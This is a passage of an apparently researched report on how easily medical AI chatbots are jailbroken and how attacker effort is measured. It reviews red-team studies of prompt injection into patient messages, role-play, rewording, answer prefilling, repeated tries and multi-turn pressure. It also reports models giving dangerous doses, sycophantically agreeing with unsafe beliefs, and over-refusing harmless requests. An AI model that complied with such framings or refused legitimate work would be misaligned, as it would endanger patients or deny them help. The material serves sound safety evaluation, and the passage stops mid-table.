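A filter can look for words associated with bomb-making, but an order for a dangerous dose uses the same words as an order for a safe one. The tripled OxyContin dose in Doctronic's note differed from a normal one only in its number, so a filter would have had to compare that number with the right dose for that patient.

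*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found a similar pattern in requests. The study gave 72 models the role of controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room, then issued 270 harmful commands as direct orders, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Another language model judged the responses, and the researchers checked 45 by hand. On average, the models broke medical ethics rules in 54.4% of cases. They refused commands to steal or to destroy equipment more often than commands to delay an emergency response or alter a medical device.

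One of the device commands was to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine. A doctor might give the same order for good reason. This command was harmful because it was unauthorised, which the model could not check. The high failure rate for such commands is partly due to this missing information, which a better-behaved model would lack too. A cautious model could still ask for confirmation before acting.

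Legitimate users also ask alarming questions. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets needs to know how many are dangerous, and so does a nurse in an emergency department. Someone planning an overdose may type much the same sentence. *CARES*, a benchmark of more than 18,000 medical prompts, therefore mixes harmful requests with harmless ones and grades each answer as acceptance, caution or refusal. A model that refused everything would look safe on the harmful requests, but it would also withhold information that the parent and the nurse need.

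Deployers cannot easily solve this by writing a stricter system prompt. Discriminability is a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and response bias is its general readiness to refuse or comply. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts change response bias more. A model with stricter instructions may therefore refuse more requests of both kinds without getting much better at telling them apart.

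Nakao and Takemoto took the 17 models that had broken the rules most often and added reminders to behave responsibly, both in the system prompt and after each command. The average rate of violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminders also made one small medical model, medgemma-4b-it, useless as an assistant by raising its refusals of harmless commands from 7% to 96.3%.

### What medical training does to refusals

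Some companies and researchers train a general model further on medical text, a process called fine-tuning. This can weaken the model's refusals.

*MedRiskEval* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests models from the viewpoint of patients as well as clinicians. An earlier version, *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (2025), compares Microsoft's medical model MediPhi-Instruct with its base model, Phi-3.5-mini. The clinician test has 450 requests that would break the American Medical Association's code of ethics. Another language model scored each answer from 1, a strict refusal, to 5, the most harmful. The base model averaged 1.46 and the medical model 1.99. In one general collection of jailbreaks, the medical model complied with 12.1% more but also refused 4% more.

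Medical training did not cause such damage on a separate set of 466 questions written from a patient's viewpoint. The MediPhi models all scored about 1.95, and Med42, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3, scored 2.0, compared with 2.2 for Llama 3 itself. The gains were in areas that depend on knowledge, such as medical misinformation. Medical training seems able to help a model correct a patient's false belief while making it more willing to assist someone who speaks as a clinician and asks for something unethical.

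Corbeil and colleagues consider the change on the clinician test minimal, because a score of 2 still allows for warnings and a limited answer, and violations begin at 3. However, an average can hide a minority of bad answers. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, and they state that their goal was to show that MediPhi had kept its base model's safety.

Other comparisons had similar results. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-message Japanese conversations that led towards a breach of medical ethics. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) includes a test of how often a model's judgement was biased, using pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's demographic details. In each row of the table, the second model is a medically trained version of the first.

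| Test | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score, 1 to 5, lower is safer (Corbeil and colleagues) | Phi-3.5-mini: 1.46 | MediPhi-Instruct: 1.99 |
| Same test | Llama 3: 1.57 | Med42: 1.82 |
| Safety score, 1 to 10, higher is safer (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B: 5.60 | II-Medical-8B: 4.50 |
| Same test | Qwen3-32B: 6.40 | II-Medical-32B: 4.85 |
| Biased judgements in 40 pairs (*Stress-testing*) | Qwen3-8B: 6 | Qwen3-8B with medical training: 13 |

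Even harmless training material can weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of a version of Llama 3.1 on harmful requests fell to between 62% and 67% after standard training on medical exam questions. Refusals also weakened after training on school mathematics and on general instructions, so the medical subject matter is probably not the cause. Question-and-answer training rewards a model for answering, and the model refuses less often if nothing in the new material reinforces refusal.

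The effect isn't universal. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant difference in safety overall, and seven of the medical models were safer. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe, which suggests that developers' choices matter. *MedSafetyBench* (2024), the source of Corbeil and colleagues' clinician test, had already shown that adding examples of safe answers to training could make medical models safer without reducing their medical skill.

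Most of these experiments used fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. A company that buys access to a leading commercial model and adds only a system prompt avoids this particular problem. Nakao and Takemoto point out that hospitals may not have that choice, because patient-data rules can make it difficult to send information to an outside company. The downloadable models these hospitals can run themselves had a median violation rate of 72.8% in the robot test, compared with 23.7% for commercial models.

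### Would a smarter model solve the problem?

If jailbreaks work because models misunderstand the situation, more capable models might resist them without any special effort, and some evidence supports this. In the robot test, newer models broke the rules less often, and among downloadable models the larger ones did better even after the researchers adjusted for release date. The oldest commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%, while the Claude models averaged 13.5%. The best commercial models also did well in Liu and colleagues' conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 9 out of 10 throughout, whereas several medical models had dropped below 4 by the third message.

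These results show that newer models are safer, but they don't show that greater intelligence is the reason. Developers also put more work into safety over the same period, and Nakao and Takemoto attribute part of the improvement to better training methods. The Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In Liu and colleagues' comparison, medical training reduced the safety of the 32-billion-parameter model more than that of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the Lancet study, larger models tended to resist false claims better, but the fairly small gpt-oss-20B was among the most resistant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has likewise found that robustness depends more on investment in safeguards than on capability.

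The tests were also milder than a determined attacker's attempts would be. The robot test used only direct commands, and Liu and colleagues wrote their conversations in advance, so they could not adapt their questions after a refusal, as an attacker would.

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making a model more capable can create new ways to attack it. Some of their attacks disguised a request in a form that GPT-4 could read but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo often could not. They concluded that developers have to make safety training as sophisticated as the model it protects.

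Greater capability should help most when the problem is a lack of knowledge. A better model is more likely to detect that a dose is three times too high, or that a supposed official notice contradicts everything else it has learned. It may also follow its system prompt more faithfully. But no model, however capable, can determine whether the user is a nurse if the text contains no evidence either way.

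## What does "easy to break" mean, and how is attacker effort measured?

"Easy" covers several kinds of effort, and an attack can require a lot of one and almost none of another. Aaron Portnoy, who breaks software for a living, called medical chatbots some of the easiest things he had ever broken. A patient without his experience might need weeks to break one, or only minutes with text copied from a forum.

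### The parts of attacker effort

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), widely used in software security, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it and published version 4.0 in 2023. The table pairs the parts of attacker effort with the closest CVSS ratings.

| Part of effort | Question | Closest rating in CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
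| Skill | What must the attacker know how to do? | Attack complexity, in part |
| Time | How long does the attack take? | None |
| Attempts | How many tries fail before one works? | Attack requirements, but only as a yes or no |
| Money | What do accounts, computing and tools cost? | None |
| Access | Does the attacker need a chat window, a staff login or the model's weights? | Attack vector and privileges required |
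| Inside knowledge | Does the attack depend on a secret about this product? | Attack complexity |
| Risk of being caught | Who might notice, and what could they do? | None |
| Reuse | Will the same method work again, or for other people? | Exploit maturity, and an optional note on automation |

These parts can substitute for one another. Someone with no skill can retype a request fifty times, and someone with money can pay for software to do it.

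Reuse matters most for how far an attack spreads, because using a jailbreak can take far less effort than finding one. An expert may spend a day finding a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all requests of a harmful kind. A stranger can then copy it in a few seconds with no skill. How long the jailbreak keeps working depends on the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, as Heidi's maker did within a week of receiving Mindgard's details. But a company cannot fix copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

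The risk of being caught depends on who monitors the system and whether they can identify the user. A clinician who jailbreaks a hospital's note-writing tool does so under their own name and could lose their job. An anonymous visitor to a public chatbot risks little more than having the conversation closed. Red teams rarely face any such risk, so their results provide almost no evidence of how many people it deters.

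### Where CVSS fits language models badly

CVSS is a good measure of the access an attacker needs. Anyone could use Doctronic's public chatbot, so attacking it required no privileges. Attacking Heidi required an ordinary user's account, which CVSS would rate as low privileges. The "user interaction" rating covers whether someone other than the attacker must do something, such as open a file, before the attack works. Neither of Mindgard's tests required this.

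Attack complexity is harder to apply. A flaw rates "high" if the attacker has to get around a built-in protection or obtain a secret about the target, and "low" otherwise. A model's trained refusals are a built-in protection, which suggests "high", but "low" seems more accurate if the attacker only has to paste in text that someone else wrote. Two careful scorers could disagree. Neither rating would distinguish a jailbreak that took ten minutes to find from one that took a working day, because FIRST deliberately leaves time and the number of attempts out of this metric.

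That omission makes sense for most software flaws, which can be exploited reliably once the conditions are right. But language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a message once and answer it in full the next time. The number of attempts needed is therefore a large part of the difficulty.

CVSS also assumes that a flaw belongs to one product and that a repair closes it, and jailbreaks often fit neither assumption.

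Finally, CVSS measures damage mainly as a loss of a computer system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that gives a dangerous dose to the person who asked for it has leaked nothing and is still running. Version 4.0 lets scorers record that a flaw could injure someone, but only as an addition to the basic score. The user interaction rating has a similar gap. Doctronic's falsified note could hurt a patient only if a physician relied on it, but the rating doesn't count that step because it comes after the attack is complete under CVSS.

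### How attempts add up

Suppose one hypothetical chatbot gives a forbidden answer on 5% of tries and another on 0.1%. If every try has the same chance of success, *p*, and no try affects another, the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, which is 20 for the first chatbot and 1,000 for the second. The chance of at least one success within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| | 5% per try | 0.1% per try |
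|---|---|---|
| Average number of tries needed | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success within 20 tries | 64% | 2% |
| Tries needed for a 50% chance | 14 | 693 |
| Average time at 30 seconds a try | 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

A tester who sent one message to each chatbot would very probably see two refusals and might conclude that the chatbots were equally safe. A distressed person who kept trying for ten minutes would get past one chatbot's refusals more often than not, but almost never past the other's.

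A real attacker's tries are rarely independent. People learn from a refusal and change their approach, which makes the next try more likely to succeed. Within one conversation, the model also processes the earlier attempts, which may make it more or less likely to comply. A company may block an account after several refused requests, which ends the series.

Requests also differ in difficulty. A chatbot could have an average success rate of 5% per try because it answers half of all harmful requests on 10% of tries and never answers the other half, no matter how often they are repeated. The chance of success within 20 tries on a randomly chosen request would then be 44%, compared with 64% if every request had the same 5% rate.

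Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. When they asked once, the model gave no harmful answers. When they asked each request 100 times in the same words, a grading model flagged at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. This attack needs no skill. Current commercial models are much better defended than Llama 2, but the result is a good reason not to treat a single refusal as proof that a model will keep refusing.

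### Timing the experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The forbidden information they extract must be roughly as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took about 10 minutes, because an attack that was already public worked on it. Jailbreaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

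This is roughly a 40-fold increase and good evidence that companies can make jailbreaking much harder when they try. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. However, it still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

These times come from specialists who do this every day, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. They also cover finding a jailbreak, so they are a poor measure of the effort needed to copy one. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, calls time "a pretty rough metric". AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the test does not capture whether a novice could use the information.

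For medicine, how jailbreak effort varies by subject matters more than how it varies by model. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A company could truthfully advertise the 5-hour figure without mentioning the 10-minute one.

AISI gives two reasons for such gaps. Some protections, such as an additional model that monitors conversations, may cover only one category of request. A category with few legitimate uses is also easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences few people.

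None of the published timings cover medical advice, but both reasons suggest that it belongs with the 10-minute requests. Companies have concentrated their strongest defences on weapons and cyberattacks. Questions about dangerous doses, unlike questions about making a virus more dangerous, often come from parents and nurses with good reasons to ask. But some companies may have built dedicated defences for the most dangerous medical requests, so a hospital should ask for test results on the requests that matter to it.

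AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a category the company had tried to protect. The attacker's effort for those requests is the time it takes to type the question.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that tests the security of AI systems, measures effort in dollars. In July 2026 it published a leaderboard of four leading companies' flagship models, together with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

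The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 from the same blocks, choosing the ones that tend to work. The researchers ran every attack on a small set of harmful requests and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on a larger set and finally on the full collection of 360 requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five areas.

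| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The table shows that a skilled attacker succeeds far more often. About one in 16 random attacks worked on Grok 4.5, compared with more than three in four of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from about one in 56 to nearly one in two. According to Timm and colleagues, the expert hit the same weak points much more often rather than finding new kinds of weakness.

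*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives an even lower figure of $24 for Grok's weakest area, cyberattacks. But all these figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took a team of specialists to build. A patient at home does not have it, so $58 is not what a jailbreak would cost that patient. The prices are better for comparing models. The $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists that this kind of search could find.

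The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, the automatic graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

The five areas do not include medical advice. Timm and colleagues argue that developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere. That inference is reasonable for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But strength in a well-defended area may not extend to the rest, since the model that held out for 5 hours on biological misuse held out for 10 minutes on other requests. A company that builds a health chatbot on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has chosen a model whose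 maker takes jailbreaks seriously, but it still does not know how the model handles a patient who wants a dangerous dose.

### What the attacker can reach

FAR.AI's tests of two other models show how much access matters. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct harmful request, but all three attacks succeeded almost every time on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

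The quickest attack took about 15 minutes and needed only the ability to type a message, which any user has. It reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version of the model. A second attack, which relied on a false claim of authority, took about 45 minutes and also needed control of the system prompt. The last took about 150 minutes and needed the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer as well.

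Extra access and time did not improve on the 15-minute attack, which already succeeded 100% of the time. It is also the only one of the three that a patient could attempt from an ordinary chat window. However, the researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's developer interface, and a medical product built on the model might have filters that would catch a well-known jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues say that people with little skill could carry out the attacks. That is plausible for a text that anyone can copy, but the times come from professional red-teamers, and the researchers did not test novices.

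In November FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%. The attack exploits the weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues found in how models begin their answers.

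A normal chat window does not let users write the model's answer, so the 99.4% is a poor guide to what patients could do. It is a better guide to what programmers with direct access to the model could do, such as an employee of a small health company or an intruder who has stolen the company's credentials. A model can be very easy for these programmers to break and fairly hard for patients.

### Persistence in a conversation

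Most people who get a refusal simply reply to it. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July Wall Street Journal report on tests by Cisco, a networking and security company. No model resisted fully, and Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation.

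FAR.AI found in the same month that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack, but both findings can be true. FAR.AI tested whether one fixed method would work on three-quarters of a long list of requests, while Cisco's researchers could adapt to each reply and, in Constantin's account, only had to elicit some information. A well-defended model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still reveal some information to a patient questioner. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the models.

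Constantin also says in the headline that success rates reached 88%. That figure matches the highest result in *Proprietary Problems*, an earlier Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026) that covered many kinds of harmful request. That result was for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode turned off. The 88% figure should not be read as the success rate for biological weapons, or for the three chatbots that Constantin names.

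Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models in two ways, with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Across the models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Three Amazon models were harder to break in conversation than with single messages, so persistence does not always help the attacker, and a good result on one test does not predict a good result on the other.

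Whether a chatbot's reasoning is turned on can matter as much as the choice of model, though patients never see this setting. Turning reasoning on reduced the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in conversation from 88.30% to 43.47%. A health company that turned reasoning off to get faster answers could make its chatbot much easier to break, even with the same system prompt.

In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded 23.18% of the time on "specialized advice", one of the three types of content on which they worked best. In other benchmarks, this label covers medical, legal and financial advice. The result is weak evidence that such advice is less well defended than information about weapons, because the figure does not separate medical requests from the rest and Cisco deliberately included prompts known to succeed often. Cisco also tested base models, without the filters and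 system prompts of a finished product.

### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

The percentages and counts from these tests can't reliably be put in one ranking. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the forbidden output. It depends on the model, what counts as an attempt, who the grader is and which requests the researchers chose.

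Nguyen and colleagues show how much the measured success rate depends on the grader. In October 2026 they published a comparison of eight kinds of attack on three small models, using the same 50 requests and three automatic graders. The simplest grader counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The third, in principle the strictest, was a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The table gives average success rates for three of the attacks.

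| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model judging content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Two of the three graders ranked translation as the best of the eight attacks, and the third ranked it as the worst. The researchers read the answers and found that the graders disagreed partly because one of the models had only translated the harmful request back into English in 31 of 50 cases. The simplest grader counted these answers as successes because the model had not refused, even though they told the attacker nothing.

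No grader was consistently the harshest. The classifier found no successes for the fictional scenario, while the language model found many. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent set of correct judgements, so they could not tell which grader was right in each case. A grader of medical answers would also need information about the correct dose, as a filter does.

The number of attempts allowed can also reverse which attack ranks higher. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 attempts, while a fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both had up to five attempts, the fictional scenario succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. The second comparison also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

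Nguyen and colleagues used a single set of requests, so their study does not measure how much the choice of requests affects the results. Cisco's results suggest the effect can be large. In conversations, 3.70% of attacks about bomb threats succeeded, compared with 61.33% of attacks about murder, averaged across the 15 models. Each figure is based on fewer than 80 attacks, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A test with many requests about murder would make any of these models look worse than a test with many requests about bomb threats.

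Evaluations also differ in what they count. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as broken if any of the allowed attempts succeeds, Cisco counts individual attacks, and FAR.AI's leaderboard counts methods that work on most requests in an area. A model could score zero on the leaderboard and well above zero on the other two measures, and all three results could be correct.

Comparisons within one study are much more reliable, because the grader, the requests and usually the number of attempts stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. For a health chatbot, this would show whether someone who gives up after two refusals is as likely to get a dangerous answer as someone who keeps trying all evening.

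## How often do attacks on medical models succeed in controlled tests?

In several published experiments on medical requests, attackers succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the effort involved varied widely. The best-known result, a 94.4% success rate, depends on software that rewrites a patient's messages without the patient knowing. In another experiment, simulated patients only kept insisting, and by their fifth message the models agreed with an unsafe belief 75.7% of the time. Most of the experiments used general models without the filters and other checks of a finished medical product, so success rates might be lower in practice.

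### Tampering with a patient's messages

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, studied what happens when someone secretly changes a patient's question before a chatbot receives it. They wrote 12 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, and in each one their software added text to the patient's message to push the model towards recommending a bad treatment. The added text was either tailored to the patient's case or cited invented research. In one conversation, a pregnant woman asks about nausea and the added text promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects.

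The researchers ran every conversation three times on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), with and without the added text. That made 216 dialogues, half of them controls. An attack counted as successful if the model's main recommendation was unsafe or wrong for that patient. The model made such a recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). The paper's breakdown by type of treatment lists only one unsafe control, but either rate is so low that the attack must have caused nearly all the bad advice. In 75 of the attacked dialogues, the model was still giving the bad advice two turns later.

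A follow-up in October 2025 used larger models and a refined attack, but tested only the thalidomide conversation. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the controls produced unsafe advice. This is good evidence that the larger models were vulnerable, but five runs are too few to measure how vulnerable. A model that failed only 60% of the time would still fail all five runs in about one set of five in 13.

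To use this attack on a real patient, someone would have to get malicious code into the patient's browser, for example through a compromised extension. Lee and colleagues simulated that step with their own code, so their success rate does not measure how difficult it is. The persuasive text is a smaller obstacle. A model cannot check who wrote a message, so a user could presumably type the same text and get a similar answer. But tampering lets an attacker target a patient who asked an honest question and has no reason to distrust the reply.

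The paper also reports success by severity of harm, but appears to have swapped two of the results. Each conversation produced nine attacked dialogues, three on each model. The paper lists four conversations as high harm and five as extremely high harm, which makes 36 and 45 dialogues, but its results give 45 and 36. The six failed attacks, all on Claude 3 Haiku, show which way round the numbers should be. Three were in the thalidomide conversation (extremely high harm) and three in conversations about opioids for a cough (high harm).

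| Harm level | Conversations | Successes as published | Successes recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| High | 4 | 42 of 45 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |
| Extremely high | 5 | 33 of 36 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

By either measure, success hardly fell as the harm became more severe. But the guardrails were stronger for the most dangerous drugs. The milder method often failed in the extremely harmful conversations, so Lee and colleagues used a stronger attack, which cited invented research, in those conversations only.

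### Role-play and fictional pretexts

Other attacks need only a chat window. In *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on eight subjects in Chinese medical ethics, including organ trafficking, bribery and the concealment of a positive HIV test. When asked directly, the models gave harmful help in close to 0% of cases. The researchers then used role-play spread over several messages, with three scripted conversations per subject for each model.

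Huang and colleagues judged 138 of the 168 responses harmful (82.1%). Their rates for the individual models add up to about 143 harmful responses (85%), a difference too small to affect the conclusion. They counted an answer as harmful even if it was general and came with warnings, which could have inflated the result. But 72.6% of the responses contained practical, detailed guidance, so a stricter definition would still give a high rate.

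This attack takes little effort. The researchers built their conversations on a published method that they say requires no special expertise. Composing a believable scenario takes some thought, but someone who already had the script could retype it in a few minutes. The researchers used the same scripts for every model, so an attacker who adapted to each reply might do better. Most of the eight subjects concern crime rather than treatment, so the study is only indirect evidence about dangerous medical advice.

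Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, used even less effort. They asked seven versions of DeepSeek and GPT to write convincing support for dubious health claims, such as that smoking is good for health, and to include two journal references. The models complied with 126 of 350 direct requests (36%). After a refusal, the researchers made up to three more attempts, typed by hand, using a fictional purpose or an assigned role. This overcame 174 of the 224 refusals. The models refused every attempt for the other 50 requests (14% of the total).

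Pairs of physicians assessed the answers and agreed closely, which makes the grading more trustworthy than in most of these studies. Each model received 50 requests, but these covered only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty. Some claims, such as that coffee is bad for the heart, were not clearly true or false, and arguing for one of these does little harm.

The article appeared in November 2026, but the tests date from February and March 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models from either company. Yang and colleagues report that more than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025. Some may still run the old versions, so the results may still matter to them. However, the researchers tested DeepSeek's public service, and a hospital's installation could have weaker or stronger protections.

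### Attacks written by software

An attacker can also use another language model to write the attacks. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built an automated red team called DAS. In its main test, DAS alters a medical exam question that a model has answered correctly, for instance by adding irrelevant detail or false answer options. If the model still answers correctly, DAS tries again, for up to five rounds.

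The typical model eventually got 94% of these questions wrong. Nearly all the models failed within one to three rounds, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generally lasted longer. The 94% is cumulative over several attempts. If an attack independently had a 43% chance of succeeding in each round, the cumulative rate would reach 94% after five rounds.

Pan and colleagues also tested the six best models on 192 health cases that were more realistic and came with marking criteria from physicians. The software was given the criteria and tried to make each model violate a criterion it had initially met. It succeeded in 76% of cases on average.

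The study uses "jailbreak" more broadly than usual, to cover all of these failures. A model that gets an altered exam question wrong has made a mistake but has not broken a rule. The results are therefore good evidence that correct medical answers are fragile, but weaker evidence about whether a user could get a forbidden dose or diagnosis.

DAS's privacy test comes closer to measuring rule-breaking. It used 81 situations in which doing what the user asked would violate American or European privacy law. The models committed the violation in 86% of cases when asked directly, without any attack. An explicit instruction to follow the law reduced the rate only to 67%.

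Building a system like DAS requires programmers, but running it takes almost no human effort. People also make some of its alterations by accident. Patients often include irrelevant details, and a doctor's note may mention what colleagues usually prescribe. In DAS's bias test, which used 415 cases, adding one sentence that appealed to a common mental shortcut, such as deference to authority, changed the models' recommendations 81.1% of the time. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so about 24% of the time.

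In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) had GPT-3.5 write prompts, with some human guidance, meant to elicit false health claims, such as that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox. They kept only the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 itself and had it write more until they had 109. They then sent each prompt three times to each of GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 981 responses. Between 81% and 89% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

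These rates apply to prompts that the researchers had already selected for success, so an ordinary user's first attempt would probably succeed less often. Even proven jailbreaks can fail when reused word for word. In the repeat test on GPT-3.5, only 85.9% of attempts succeeded, although every prompt had worked on that model before.

In this attack, the attacker mainly has to read GPT-3.5's output and ask for more. The answers were meant for social media, so the likely victims are people who read the posts. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the three targets, as the grader after comparing its judgements with human ones on only 20 responses.

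### Rewording and insistence

The easiest attacks only reword a question. In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) tested changes that a patient with no technical knowledge might make. MedGemma-4B is a small medical model whose weights anyone can download. According to Google's documentation, it should not give exact doses, definitive diagnoses or certain other kinds of advice. Buskila wrote 250 questions asking for such advice, put each in six wordings and sent every version three times, which produced 4,500 answers.

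The model gave the forbidden advice in 29.0% of cases when asked plainly. Presenting the question as study material raised the rate to 53.1%, and attributing an unsafe claim to the user's doctor instead raised it to 43.7%. Blunt commands to answer or to ignore the rules had no statistically significant effect. Hussain and colleagues likewise found that models mostly refused when told to disregard their instructions. These models apparently complied more readily when given a plausible reason than when given an order.

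Each of Buskila's attacks took at most a sentence or two and needed no follow-up. One of the worst answers gave an invented daily dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a six-month-old. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because three automatic graders gave the same label to only 36.1% of the answers. Buskila reports that the attacks rank in the same order whichever grader is used.

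Patients can also push a model into unsafe advice without meaning to attack it. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 written conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief and pressures the model to agree. The patient might refuse to seek care for a serious symptom or insist on an inappropriate medicine. Each conversation has five patient messages, and a physician reviewed what the safe advice should be in every case. The researchers ran the conversations on 20 models under four sets of instructions.

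The models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of their first answers and 58.5% of their second, after one round of pressure. The rate fell to 39.0% in the third answer, mostly because the models gave more noncommittal answers, then rose to 75.7% by the fifth. The first answers serve as a control because they show that the models usually gave safe advice before the patient argued.

The starting rate of unsafe answers is similar to the rate in ordinary use. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions were unsafe.

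A language model graded Joy and Farhan's conversations and agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 100. It counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all, even with warnings, so the percentages might overstate how often a patient would come away with bad advice. But the effort required is about as low as possible, because the patient needs no technique or deception and may sincerely believe everything they say.

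### Differences between models

The table shows the best and worst results in each study that compared models from more than one company. The rows measure different things, so the percentages are only comparable within a row.

| Study and outcome | Most resistant | Least resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: unsafe treatment | Claude 3 Haiku: 83.3% | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite: 100% |
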